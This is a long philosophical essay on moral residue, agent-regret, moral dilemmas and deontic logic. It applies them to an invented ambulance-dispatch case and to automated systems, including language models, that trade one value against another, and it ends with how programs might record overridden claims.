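# Moral residue and forgiveness for automated systems that trade one value against another

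## Trade-offs, mistakes and the terms needed to judge them

A value trade-off is a choice that favors one value, or one person's claim, over another that also has weight. Automated systems now make or recommend some of these choices, such as which patient to see first, which post to take down, and how frank to be with someone who asks for advice. Philosophers use the term *moral residue* for whatever remains owed, felt or true after a choice that left a genuine claim unmet, and some hold that it remains even when the choice was right. Forgiveness is one way people deal with what a wrong leaves behind. Whether either idea applies when a machine made the choice is disputed.

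### One ambulance, two callers

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, an automated dispatch system has one free ambulance and two callers, A and B. An ambulance would raise A's chance of survival from 30% to 70%, a gain of 40 percentage points, and B's from 25% to 60%, a gain of 35. The system's rule is to send the ambulance where it most increases a caller's chance of survival, so it sends the ambulance to A, and B dies.

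The rule sends the ambulance to A because the expected number of survivors is then 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.95, compared with 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90 if it goes to B. Over a hundred pairs of callers like these, the rule saves about five more people than the opposite choice would. It also lowers B's chance of survival by 35 percentage points, from 60% to 25%. If B dies, it is harder to say whether the rule caused the death, because B might have died anyway. Of every hundred people in B's position, 75 die without an ambulance and 40 die with one, so if ambulances never make things worse, a little under half of those who die waiting would have lived with one.

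The same events could have three different histories. In version 1, the estimates were right. In version 2, B's true gain was 50 points, from 25% to 75%, but B's caller misreported the symptoms and nobody could have known. In version 3, B's true gain was also 50 points, and the caller described everything correctly. The system underrated B because its training records were poor for callers speaking a second language, a fault its makers could have found.

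| | B's gain as estimated | B's true gain | Source of the error | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 35 points | 35 points | none | justified loss |
| Version 2 | 35 points | 50 points | false report that nobody could have detected | blameless mistake |
| Version 3 | 35 points | 50 points | poor training records that the makers could have checked | faulty weighing |

B's family could not tell these cases apart on the night, because in each one they called, they waited, and B died. The cases differ in what the right ranking was and in what somebody could have done about a wrong one.

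Version 1 counts as a justified loss only if greatest gain is a defensible rule, which the case assumes. B started out in slightly more danger than A (25% against 30%), so a service that sent its first ambulance to whoever was in the most danger would have chosen B in all three versions. A reader who prefers another rule can change the numbers so that it picks A, and the three versions will still differ in the same way.

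The difference between a loss and a mistake is easier to see at scale. Suppose the system meets 1,000 such conflicts a year and misranks the callers in 4% of them. Each conflict leaves one caller without the ambulance, so 1,000 claims go unmet, 40 of them because of mistakes. A system that never erred would still leave 1,000 claims unmet, though a different caller would go without in those 40 cases. Only more ambulances would reduce the total. The error rate also doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. It would be 4% whether the 40 were misreported calls scattered at random across the city or underrated calls that all came from second-language speakers.

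### Systems that already trade one claim against another

Real ambulance services face a version of this problem. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, ran a randomised trial at two Swedish dispatch centres, covering 1,245 situations in which an ambulance came free while two or more patients were waiting. In about half of them, the dispatcher decided as usual. In the rest, the screen also marked the patient to whom a machine-learning model gave the highest risk score. In 68.3% of situations with the tool and 62.5% without it, the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs, as the crews later measured them, were worst. Random choice would have done so in 55.7%. The difference between the two groups is of borderline statistical significance, and the researchers warn that a different random seed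 in their handling of missing data can move it to either side of the threshold.

Unlike the invented case, the trial covered only low-priority calls and left the final choice to staff, though the mark clearly influenced them. The patient with the highest score got the first ambulance 80.9% of the time when dispatchers could see the mark and 54.0% when they could not. Still, the trial makes the 4% in the dispatch case look optimistic, because even with the tool, nearly a third of first ambulances went to somebody other than the sickest patient. Not all of these were errors in the sense of versions 2 and 3, since vital signs measure how ill a patient is, not how much an ambulance would help. Many probably happened because nobody can learn much about a patient's condition over the telephone.

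The Swedish tool also shows where software can contain a trade-off. Its risk score combines four predictions, weighted in the ratio 4:2:1:1. In order, they are an abnormal first examination by the crew, transport with lights and sirens, treatment before arrival at hospital, and hospital admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days. A likely abnormal examination therefore counts four times as much as a likely admission or death. Spangler and colleagues chose the ratio for a technical reason, to make the score behave like a standard score of vital signs. But the ratio also helps determine which of two patients the screen marks, and therefore which one waits.

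Evidence of this quality is rare. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review of the field, places five studies under dispatch support. Three built and tested models on old records, one compared a language model with experts on written scenarios, and one was a randomised trial.

Philosophers have mostly worked with other examples. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, treats medical triage, such as the allocation of ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic, as perhaps the paradigm of a choice in which neither obligation outweighs the other, and gives the unavoidable crash of a driverless car as a similar case. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, explains that the car's own computer would have to decide what to do in such a crash, because there is no time to ask a human supervisor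 and the connection might fail. His less dramatic examples include a diagnostic program that has to balance missed disease against over-diagnosis, and a program deciding on foreclosures that ought to consider what happens to the people in the house. Content moderation involves a similar trade-off, because a filter strict enough to spare one user abuse will also silence some users who meant no harm.

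Ordinary requests to language models can involve value conflicts. *Constitutional Value Potentials* is a useful source of examples because its test messages put two values in conflict without naming either one.

In *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), one user wants a five-star review of a cousin's café but has not been there yet. Another has a friend's permission to share her breakup story in a newsletter and wants the piece to include the specifics. A third has decided to cash out a retirement account early to buy a food truck. In the third case, the values at stake are the user's own wellbeing and autonomy. In the first two, the diners who trust the review or the friend may be harmed, and they are in roughly B's position because they are outside the conversation.

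The companies that build these models know that their principles conflict. In *Claude's constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, the company says it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules because judgment can weigh competing considerations in situations that the writers of a rule did not foresee. It accepts that this makes the models somewhat less predictable. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases that written principles don't settle. They generated more than 300,000 requests, each of which forces a choice between two values, and put them to twelve models from four companies. One request asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board that a move to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The models' responses differed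 substantially in more than 70,000 cases. The team also checked five OpenAI models against the specification that OpenAI publishes for them. All five fell short, or arguably did, in 1.1% of a random sample of the requests and in 5.1% of a sample on which their responses had differed strongly. The researchers read such cases and found that some principles in the specification directly contradict each other.

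Those requests were built to produce conflict, so they don't show how often it occurs in use. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) had a language model label 10,000 opening messages from real conversations with ChatGPT. Ninety-two sought personal advice, and 23 of those, or 25%, involved two central values that conflict on a standard psychological map of human values. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 17% to 35%. The messages are also old. They come from a collection that ran from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). A rate of 23 in 10,000 is low, although Poole and Jahanbakhsh left out conflicts that arise in other kinds of task or later in a conversation. Even a low rate produces many trade-offs when a chatbot is widely used.

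Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) provides a mild real parallel to version 3. The study compared 309,815 conversations in twenty languages, with statistical controls for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Claude's answers leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian, so two people with the same business plan might come away with different impressions of its quality. Anthropic names uneven training data, which was also the problem for B in version 3, as one possible cause. It does not know whether that is the cause, or how much of the variation is undesirable, since conversational manners also differ between languages.

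### Obligation, blame and fitting response

Distinguishing the three versions requires a few terms from moral philosophy. The first is *pro tanto obligation*, an obligation that counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed by others. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch has a pro tanto obligation to turn up. If she misses the lunch because she stops to help at a road accident, she does the right thing, but her promise was still a reason to go. An ambulance service has a pro tanto obligation to A and another to B. In version 1, the obligation to A is weightier, which settles what the service should do. A *moral dilemma* in the strict sense requires two obligations, neither of which outweighs the other, as might happen if both gains were 40 points.

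A *justification* shows that an act was not wrong, all things considered. An *excuse* concedes that the act was wrong but shows that the agent is not to blame for it. The woman who missed lunch has a justification. If she had missed it because a stranger had tampered with her watch, she would have an excuse. In version 1, the choice was justified, because A should have had the ambulance given the rule and the true figures. In version 2, the choice was excusable, at least if what is right depends on the facts, because the facts favoured B and nobody could have known them. Some philosophers think what is right depends on the available evidence instead, and they would call the choice in version 2 justified as well. On either view, nobody is to blame in version 2, and the ambulance went to the caller it could help less.

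Neither defence applies to version 3, because the ranking was wrong and the ignorance behind it was avoidable. How avoidable it was depends on what a reasonable check would have shown, and the Swedish trial gives an example of such a check. Spangler and colleagues tested whether a patient's age, sex or type of complaint still predicted the vital signs after accounting for the model's risk score. If it did, the score was missing something about that group. Age and sex added nothing, but two of the 41 types of complaint, fever and difficulty breathing, did. The same test with the caller's language in place of age could have exposed the fault in version 3. If the service had kept no record of callers' languages and had no reason to suspect a problem, the case would be closer to version 2. The line between a blameless mistake and faulty weighing therefore moves as testing gets easier and makers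 learn more about where their systems fail.

An attitude is *fitting* when its object has the features that the attitude presents it as having. Fear presents a thing as dangerous, so fear of a harmless spider does not fit. Fit is separate from usefulness. An employee may find it useful to admire a vain and incompetent manager, but that does not make the admiration fitting. The distinction matters here because people can easily mistake the comfort of forgiving a system for evidence that forgiveness fits. If B's sister would sleep better after forgiving the dispatch system, she has a reason to want to forgive it, but the system may still not be a fitting object of forgiveness.

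That depends partly on what sort of thing the system is. A *moral agent* is a being that can have duties and be to blame for breaking them. A *moral patient* is a being that can be wronged. Most adults are both, a newborn child is only a patient, and a thermostat is neither. A and B are moral patients. The people who built the system and those who run it are moral agents, so version 3 can be somebody's fault whether or not the software could be a moral agent too. That question is contested, and the terms "justification" and "excuse" do not settle it. An excuse clears someone who might otherwise have been to blame, so the term does not apply to the system's own conduct if the system could never be to blame.

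The system that sent the ambulance to A raises three questions. Does its choice leave moral residue, and does the answer differ between a justified loss, a blameless mistake and faulty weighing? Is forgiveness a fitting response to any of the three? Can an artificial agent bear residue or be forgiven at all, or does whatever is still owed to B's family fall to the people behind it?

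## What moral residue is and whether a justified choice leaves any

In version 1 of the dispatch case, the justified loss, B died even though nobody made a mistake. Whether the choice left any residue depends partly on what "residue" means, because philosophers use the word for a feeling, a duty, and a moral stain on the person who chose.

### A feeling, a duty or a stain

Someone who has rightly let another person down may still feel bad about it in several ways. Regret is the wish that things had gone better, and a person can regret events she had no part in, such as a fire at a neighbour's house. Remorse includes the belief that one has done wrong. Sussman, in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, treats guilt as a close relative of remorse that focuses less on the act than on oneself and what one deserves. The British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term *agent-regret* for the regret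 a person feels about a harm as something she herself did, even without fault.

Residue can also be a duty that the choice leaves outstanding. W. D. Ross, whose 1930 book *The Right and the Good* is the main source of the modern idea of a pro tanto obligation, discussed someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise because another person urgently needs help. He thought the promise-breaker should still make it up to the promisee in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* uses his case to show that people can have reason to apologise or explain without having done wrong. Such a duty doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. A person who feels dreadful may owe nothing more, and a company can owe a customer a refund although companies feel nothing.

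The idea of a stain is, roughly, that a person can commit a moral failure even when she had no better option. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will die, and says that both will die if she refuses. Many readers think that she does something terrible whichever child she names, and that this would be true even if she felt nothing. Writers on "dirty hands" in politics make a similar claim about some leaders.

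Writers on nursing and medicine use the term more narrowly. In a 1984 book on nursing ethics, Andrew Jameton coined the term *moral distress* for what a nurse goes through when she believes she knows the right thing to do but her institution stops her from doing it. Later writers used *moral residue* for the distress that stays with her afterwards. Elizabeth Epstein and Ann Hamric proposed in 2009 that moral residue builds up over a career because distress falls only partway after each bad case, so the next case starts from a higher level.

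A nurse in moral distress typically thinks she took part in the wrong decision, but the hardest case for philosophers is a person who thinks she made the right one. The nurse's distress is a psychological fact, and she may feel it over a decision that was correct. A dispatcher who wanted to send the ambulance to B, and watched the system send it to A, might carry residue in the clinical sense for years, but that would not show that the system chose wrongly.

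### Why a defeated claim might persist

Much of the philosophical discussion starts from Bernard Williams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that he thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic theory to capture. His 1965 paper *Ethical Consistency* compared moral conflict with conflicts between beliefs and conflicts between desires.

Suppose a woman believes that a shop closes at six and also that it stays open all evening on Thursdays. On a Thursday she notices the conflict, checks the sign on the door, and finds that the shop closes at six every day. People stop holding a belief when they find out it is false, so she drops the second belief and has no reason to miss it. Now suppose she has one free evening and wants both to go to a concert and to see her sister. If she goes to the concert, she may still wish she had seen her sister.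 Her choice didn't show that the other desire was a mistake, so it can survive as regret for what she missed.

Williams thought moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire. Deciding that one obligation outweighs another does not show that the weaker one was an error. In the dispatch case, the decision to help A first does not show that B had no claim to help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he held that rational people must regard conflicts among their beliefs as something they can eliminate, but need not regard ethical conflicts that way. Sussman, who disagrees with Williams about much else, accepts the contrast. Someone who finds the overall case for a belief decisive cannot rationally be reluctant to hold it because one piece of evidence points the other way. But she can rationally be reluctant to do what she knows is her duty, such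 as letting one patient die to save five.

The comparison does not settle the question, because a defeated reason can persist without leaving anything to regret. A witness's honest but mistaken statement is still evidence after better evidence has outweighed it, but nobody has to make amends for rejecting it. Fives (2024) raises a similar objection to Williams's argument that moral obligations can conflict. Fives says Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should feel regret for not acting on a defeated reason.

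One candidate for that step is value pluralism, the view that there are several basic kinds of good and that more of one does not replace another. Someone who chooses kindness over frankness loses something, because kindness does not contain what is good about frankness, whereas someone who takes a £20 note over a £10 note loses nothing, because the larger note has everything good about the smaller one. Lisa Tessman, in a 2015 book, goes further and distinguishes negotiable from non-negotiable moral requirements. Some other good can make up for failing to meet a negotiable requirement, but failing to meet a non-negotiable one imposes a loss that no one should have to bear and that no benefit can counterbalance.

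Pluralism about values explains some of the trade-offs that language models face, such as the one between wellbeing and autonomy in the food-truck request. It explains less about the dispatch case, where both callers stand to gain the same good, a better chance of survival. Sophie's case also involves only one kind of good, since she has the same reason to save each child.

In these cases, a choice seems to leave residue because people are distinct and irreplaceable. If a single patient had to choose between a treatment that raised her chance of survival by 40 points and one that raised it by 35, she could take the better treatment and have nothing to regret in giving up the other, because she would get the larger gain herself. In version 1, A gains 40 points, B loses the chance to gain 35, and A's survival does nothing for B. This supplies at least part of the step that Fives asks for, because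 it identifies someone whose claim the good outcome leaves unmet, but it does not yet show that anyone should feel guilty.

### The lorry driver and agent-regret

In his best-known example of a bad feeling without fault, from the essay "Moral Luck", Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child. In Sussman's retelling, the driver was sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed in a well-kept vehicle. Williams thought we would expect him to feel something different from what a bystander feels, and to want to make amends in person, a wish that a payment from an insurance fund would not satisfy. The case is not a value trade-off, because the driver never chose between two people's claims, and it is closer to the blameless mistake in version 2 than to version 1. It is still relevant because it separates the question of residue from the question of fault.

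MacKenzie's *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* illustrates the puzzle with a less terrible accident. In January 2006, Nick Flynn, a visitor to the Fitzwilliam Museum in Cambridge, tripped on his shoelace and smashed several Qing vases. If he had reproached himself, most people would have told him that he had done nothing wrong. If he had shrugged the accident off, many of the same people would have thought less of him for having the very attitude they would otherwise have urged on him. On what MacKenzie calls the Standard View, people are not morally responsible for consequences outside their control, so self-reproach looks irrational here. Williams rejected that conclusion and called a standard of rationality that excluded such feelings "an insane concept of rationality", because people cannot detach themselves from the unintended results of what they do and still keep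 their identity as agents.

Sussman thinks this is too quick, since one can respect agent-regret while denying that it is rational. Most people are biased in their own favour, so a decent driver should doubt his own innocence until others confirm it. Withholding an apology he owes is also worse than offering one nobody needs. And the parents will probably blame him at first, when arguing with them would be cruel. On this view, someone who never felt agent-regret would probably be arrogant or shallow, even if the feeling itself were confused.

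MacKenzie objects to explanations based on self-doubt. A cook whose clam chowder sets off an allergy that nobody knew about can be certain that she is innocent and still feel that she ought to apologise. Such explanations would also predict the feeling in people who don't have it. Other visitors at the museum might wonder whether they should have warned Nick about his shoelace, but they would not feel as he did, because they did not break the vases.

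Sussman's own defence of agent-regret starts just before the accident. The lorry is about to kill a child, so the child or a bystander would be entitled to use force to stop it, even though the driver is innocent. Bad luck has made enemies of people who have done each other no wrong. Afterwards they need a way to acknowledge together that the conflict is over, and apology and forgiveness are the only rituals available. So the driver asks for forgiveness, expecting the parents to say there is nothing to forgive. Sussman compares this with how he offers to pay when he has dinner with his richer father. The offer is sincere, even though he knows his father will and should insist on paying.

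Unexpectedly, this account implies that a human dispatcher would have better grounds for agent-regret in version 2 than in version 1. Sussman notes that agent-regret attaches mainly to actions, because it is rarely permissible to use force against people who blamelessly fail to help. His exception is a doctor who reasonably but wrongly believes that a patient is faking and refuses to treat him. Similarly, the ambulance service in version 2 had good grounds for a false belief about B, and somebody who knew the truth might have been entitled to redirect the ambulance. Nobody had that right in version 1, because A had the stronger claim.

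MacKenzie treats agent-regret as part of a social practice, much as embarrassment is part of etiquette. Suppose a man arrives at a black-tie wedding in jeans and a torn T-shirt because the airline lost his luggage. He is embarrassed and apologises, and the couple tell him not to worry. Nobody finds this paradoxical, because etiquette prescribes both the apology and the reply. People can ask whether his embarrassment fits the rules of etiquette, or whether etiquette is worth having. But MacKenzie thinks it makes no sense to ask whether embarrassment, taken by itself, fits a theory of responsibility, and says the same of agent-regret. The practice is useful because bad luck leaves grieving people with nobody to blame, and it lets them treat the person who caused the harm as the one to blame for a time.

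This explains the mixed reactions to the lorry driver better than self-doubt does. It leaves some doubt about whether agent-regret is fitting, because a practice can help people while giving some of them a false view of themselves. Even if a custom that makes people ashamed of an illness works well, we can criticize it because illness is nothing to be ashamed of. MacKenzie allows criticism of a practice as a whole, so a critic could make this objection to agent-regret too. The critic would have to show that the driver's feeling contains a false belief about fault, and Williams's point was that it need not.

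### From guilt to moral dilemmas

Some philosophers take the feelings that follow hard choices as evidence that moral dilemmas are real. Their standard example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, who described a student in occupied France. The student wanted to join the Free French forces, but his mother lived with him and he was her only consolation. Whichever he chose, it seems that he would feel guilty and that he would be right to. The argument from such cases has two premises and a conclusion:

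1. Guilt can be fitting even after the best choice available.
2. Guilt is fitting only if the person has done wrong.
3. Therefore the best choice available can be wrong.

*The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal* (Cholbi, 2016) considers a person who can do either of two acts but not both. If self-reproach is rational whichever act she performs, and rational only after wrongdoing, then she could not have avoided doing wrong. Her guilt must be fitting in both cases, so it is not enough that she would feel guilty either way. *Moral dilemmas* (Nair, 2015) gives a compact version of the same argument.

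The strength of the conclusion depends on what "wrong" means. Almost everyone would agree that the best choice can be wrong if that meant only that something of value is lost. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, uses a stronger sense, in which a person in a genuine dilemma does something that is a proper ground for blame or guilt, whatever she chooses. The argument needs to establish that the best choice can be wrong in this stronger sense, which its critics deny.

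Many critics say that regret, not guilt, is fitting after the best choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives Edmund Santurri's example of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she causes, but she will not think that she did wrong, and she will be right. Regret can be as strong as guilt, but guilt includes the belief that one has done wrong. So anyone who insists that Sartre's student should feel guilt, and not just deep regret, is assuming that he does wrong either way, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

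This reply is especially convincing in cases like the dispatch case. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan considers a doctor with two patients who need him equally and finds it implausible that he is guilty whichever one he saves. Sophie's case is harder for the critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a Sophie who felt no guilt would seem to have something morally wrong with her. Critics can answer that her lack of guilt would be a bad sign about her love for her children even if guilt would be inaccurate, so the feeling alone can't settle the dispute.

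Others deny that guilt is fitting only after wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Bill, who is driving carefully when a boy named Johnny sledges under his car and dies. Most people would understand why Bill feels guilty, but an understandable feeling may still be inaccurate. Another suggestion is that guilt is rational because it moves people to pay compensation or reform institutions. Cholbi objects that these effects show only that guilt is useful, not that it is an accurate response to what happened.

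Cholbi also doubts that real dilemmas would explain self-reproach, because a person who learned that she could not have avoided doing wrong might well feel relieved. His own explanation is that people assume, when they deliberate, that every moral conflict has a solution. He calls this a *regulative ideal*, Immanuel Kant's idea of an aim that guides an inquiry although nobody knows whether it is attainable. Scientists, for example, might look for a unified theory without knowing whether there is one. A conflict that seems insoluble threatens the ideal and produces self-reproach, even in someone who chose well, while onlookers feel sympathy instead.

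Cholbi's explanation fits agonising choices better than it fits version 1, because the self-reproach he describes grows as the conflict becomes harder to resolve, and the dispatch rule resolves this one easily. B would lose just as much if the choice were agonising, so an account that ties residue to the difficulty of choosing leaves out that loss.

### Two obligations and a contradiction

Some opponents of dilemmas think that the whole idea is incoherent. Their argument uses *deontic logic*, the logic of obligation, in which O(A) can stand for "the service ought to help A". To make the dispatch case a strict dilemma, suppose that both callers would gain 40 points. The derivation then runs as follows:

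1. O(A): the service ought to help A.
2. O(B): the service ought to help B.
3. The service cannot help both.
4. If O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B). This is the *agglomeration principle*.
5. So O(A and B), from 1, 2 and 4.
6. If O(A and B), then the service can help both. This is an instance of "ought implies can".
7. So it is not the case that O(A and B), from 3 and 6.

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of the assumptions has to go.

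Williams kept "ought implies can" and gave up agglomeration, the inference from "I ought to do each" to "I ought to do both". He held that a person who understands her situation thinks she ought to do each thing, but not that she ought to do both. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees that agglomeration is the problem but thinks Williams's solution is too crude. Suppose the law says that Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and that Smith, a pacifist, ought not to fight. He ought to perform the alternative service, but standard deontic logic reaches that conclusion only by combining the two obligations. Beirlaen proposes to allow agglomeration whenever the agent can do both things. If two people call an ambulance service that has two free ambulances, it ought to help both. If it has only one, it ought to help each caller but has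 no obligation to help both, so there is no contradiction. Beirlaen leaves the detailed logic for later work.

Tessman instead gives up "ought implies can." In *Moral Failure: On the Impossible Demands of Morality*, she argues that non-negotiable requirements can conflict and still bind the person who cannot meet them all. This fits the horror of Sophie's situation. But it also means that people can be morally required to do what nobody is able to do, which makes morality a poor guide to action in the cases where people most want guidance.

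In a 1980 paper, Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that dilemmas do not make a moral code inconsistent. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them. "Help A" and "help B" pass this test, because there could have been two ambulances. As Greenspan reports, she added a second-order principle that people should avoid situations of conflict. Her definition makes the rules consistent, but it does not by itself block the derivation of a contradiction from a dilemma, which also relies on agglomeration and "ought implies can". A defender of dilemmas still has to reject or restrict one of the two.

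Philosophers who deny that dilemmas exist, including Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman, keep both principles and reject the claim that O(A) and O(B) are both true. They can say that when A and B have equally strong claims to help, the service ought to help A or B, and does its whole duty by helping either. This seems natural in many cases. Few people think that a rescuer who can save only one of two drowning swimmers does wrong whichever one she saves. It seems less natural in Sophie's case, where both choices look forbidden and not merely less than ideal.

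The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out another derivation, which it considers harder for defenders of dilemmas to escape. It assumes that the same act cannot be both obligatory and forbidden, and that an obligation to do one act carries over to any other act that the first makes unavoidable. With one ambulance, helping B means leaving A without help, so if the service ought to help B, it ought not to help A. But it also ought to help A, which makes helping A both obligatory and forbidden. Beirlaen's repair does not block this argument, because the argument never combines the two obligations. Defenders usually deny that obligations carry over. They can cite a puzzle about the Good Samaritan, who can help an injured man only if somebody has injured him. The Samaritan ought to help, but it does not follow that somebody ought to have injured the man.

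Neither derivation applies to version 1 as originally described, where the gains are unequal. If "ought" means what the service ought to do all things considered, O(B) is false, because A's claim is weightier. If "ought" expresses a pro tanto obligation, O(A) and O(B) are both true without contradiction, because each obligation can count in favour of an act without the two adding up to a duty to do the impossible. Someone can therefore believe both that logic rules out moral dilemmas and that B's claim survived the decision against it.

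### The hiker and the cabin

The best evidence that a claim survives a justified choice to override it may come from rights, where the argument doesn't depend on guilt. In a 1978 article, the philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm until the storm passes. Almost everybody thinks that she acted permissibly but also that she owes the owner compensation.

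Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing and violating a right makes sense of both judgments. Infringing a right means acting against it, and violating a right means infringing it without justification. The hiker infringed the owner's right to his property but did not violate it. If the emergency had cancelled his right, it would be hard to see why she should owe him more for the furniture she burned than for dead branches from the forest.

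The debt may have another explanation, such as that it is fair for the person who benefits to bear the cost. Some philosophers think that rights have built-in exceptions, so the owner never had a right to keep freezing hikers out, but the exception comes with a duty to pay. And not every gesture towards a disappointed person shows that she had a right. In an example from Simon Blackburn, a coach correctly picks Agnes for the team ahead of Belinda, then encourages Belinda and offers her tips. This is basic decency, and Belinda had no right to a place. The hiker owes the money whichever explanation is correct, so the case is good evidence that a justified act can leave a duty behind, but weaker evidence that the duty comes from an infringed right.

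B's position differs from the cabin owner's because B did not own the ambulance. If B had only a right to fair consideration, the service respected that right in version 1. If everyone in an emergency has a right to an ambulance, the service infringed B's right with a good justification, and the case for compensation is stronger. The argument from benefit is also weaker than in the hiker's case, because A gained from the choice and it would be odd to make A pay.

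### What version 1 leaves behind

If a human dispatcher had made the choice in version 1, she would have had good reason to regret it. Guilt and remorse would not fit, because the choice was not wrong. Sussman thinks that people who override a serious moral reason should act with some reluctance, even when they are sure they are right. Whether a program could have any such feeling is a separate question.

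The case for a stain is weak. If the duty to rescue B was non-negotiable in Tessman's sense, the service failed morally even though it could not have done better. But most people do not think the rescuer with two drowning swimmers fails morally. It would also be strange if a service with 1,000 such conflicts a year had 1,000 moral failures however well it chose, while a richer city with enough ambulances had none.

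An outstanding duty is the most plausible residue. Sussman discusses a doctor who rightly leaves one patient to treat several others. She may owe that patient an explanation of why his needs were less pressing, and evidence that she gave him the same respect as the rest. She should listen to his protests without taking offence, and she may have reason to make an extra effort for him in future. None of this requires her to admit fault. In version 1, B is dead, so the service can explain its decision only to B's family. It can truthfully say it is sorry it could not reach B, but apologising for the decision as if it were wrong would be misleading.

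Sussman adds that someone who repeatedly loses out to people with more pressing needs has a stronger claim to help the next time. He regards this as a matter of fairness, not repayment for a wrong. The stronger claim comes too late for B, but it could apply to a patient who keeps waiting behind others or to a district whose callers usually come second.

Under Marcus's principle, people also have a duty to arrange their affairs so that their obligations don't conflict, regardless of who lost. A city whose callers often compete for one ambulance therefore has a reason to buy more. Some philosophers distinguish conflicts that the world imposes from those a person creates by her own wrongdoing, as when she makes two promises she knows she can't both keep. If officials had cut the ambulance fleet without good reason, the choice of A over B would still be justified, but remorse could be a fitting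 response to the cut.

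## How a program can keep or discard the claim it overrides

If the ambulance service in version 1 owes B's family an explanation, somebody has to know that B had a claim and how strong it was. The simplest dispatch program would not keep that information. It would compare A's gain of 40 points with B's gain of 35 and return only the name "A".

The output would be the same whether B stood to gain 5 points or 39. Once the program has returned "A", it can overwrite B's figures with the next caller's, and nothing it does later will depend on them.

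### What technical regret counts

In machine learning, *regret* is the value of the best attainable choice minus the value of the choice made. Researchers usually add it up over many decisions to see how fast a system learns. In the dispatch case, the value of a choice is the true gain of the caller who gets the ambulance.

| | Value obtained | Best attainable value | Technical regret | B's unmet claim |
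|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (justified loss) | 40 | 40 | 0 | 35 |
| Version 2 (blameless mistake) | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Version 3 (faulty weighing) | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50 |

Technical regret tracks mistakes, so it is zero in version 1, although B had a claim worth 35 points and got nothing. It has the same value in versions 2 and 3, and therefore does not distinguish a blameless mistake from one that was the system's fault. A variant could compare the choice with the one a competent system would have made on the same evidence. This variant would be 0 in version 2 and 10 in version 3, which follows fault more closely, but it would still be 0 in version 1.

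Changing the unit of value from points of survival to claims met would not help, because the program would still have no regret after meeting only one claim. Regret is measured against the alternatives that were open at the time, and with one ambulance the program could not have helped both callers.

The two quantities also differ greatly in size. Suppose that 960 of the year's 1,000 conflicts have the figures of version 1 and the other 40 have those of version 3. Total regret is 40 × 10 = 400 points, or about four deaths that perfect ranking would have prevented. The unmet claims total 960 × 35 + 40 × 50 = 35,600 points, or about 356 deaths that a second ambulance would have prevented. Reducing regret to zero would lower the unmet claims only to 35,200 points.

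### Rules that lose without disappearing

A program can also represent the two claims as separate reasons instead of numbers on one scale. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, propose such a design for agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a prototype and called it a reason-based artificial moral agent.

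The design uses *default rules*, which have the form "if X, then do Y" and hold unless a stronger rule defeats them. The logic comes from the philosopher John Horty. In the researchers' example, an agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, and they eventually drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent pushes a person in if it steps onto their square of the bridge. It has two rules: if someone is on the bridge, wait; if someone is drowning, rescue them.

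A conflict arises when one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge between the agent and the water where help is needed. The agent then works through these steps:

1. It reads off the morally relevant facts and finds that both rules apply.
2. For each rule, it lists the next moves that would comply. Rescuing requires a step down onto the bridge. Waiting allows any move except that one.
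3. It looks for a move that appears on both lists. There is none, so it adds "I cannot both wait and rescue" to its stock of facts.
4. It checks whether one rule has priority. If rescuing ranks above waiting, the rescue rule defeats the other and the agent goes to the rescue.
5. If it has no ranking, each rule on its own forms a consistent set of obligations, which Horty calls a *proper scenario*. The agent picks one at random and blocks every move that would break it.

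Dargasz explains that the random choice prevents paralysis. She compares an agent without it to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves in a philosophers' story because it cannot choose between two equally tempting piles of hay. Afterwards, a *moral judge*, either a person or another program, may tell the agent that it should have rescued the swimmer because the swimmer was drowning. The agent then ranks rescuing above waiting in future conflicts of the same kind.

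If the draw favours waiting and the agent waits, then by its own logic it has done everything it ought to do, because its overall obligation was to wait or to rescue. Those who deny that moral dilemmas exist give the same account of two equally strong claims. But Dargasz also describes this kind of move as violating the duty to rescue, since the rescue rule still applies.

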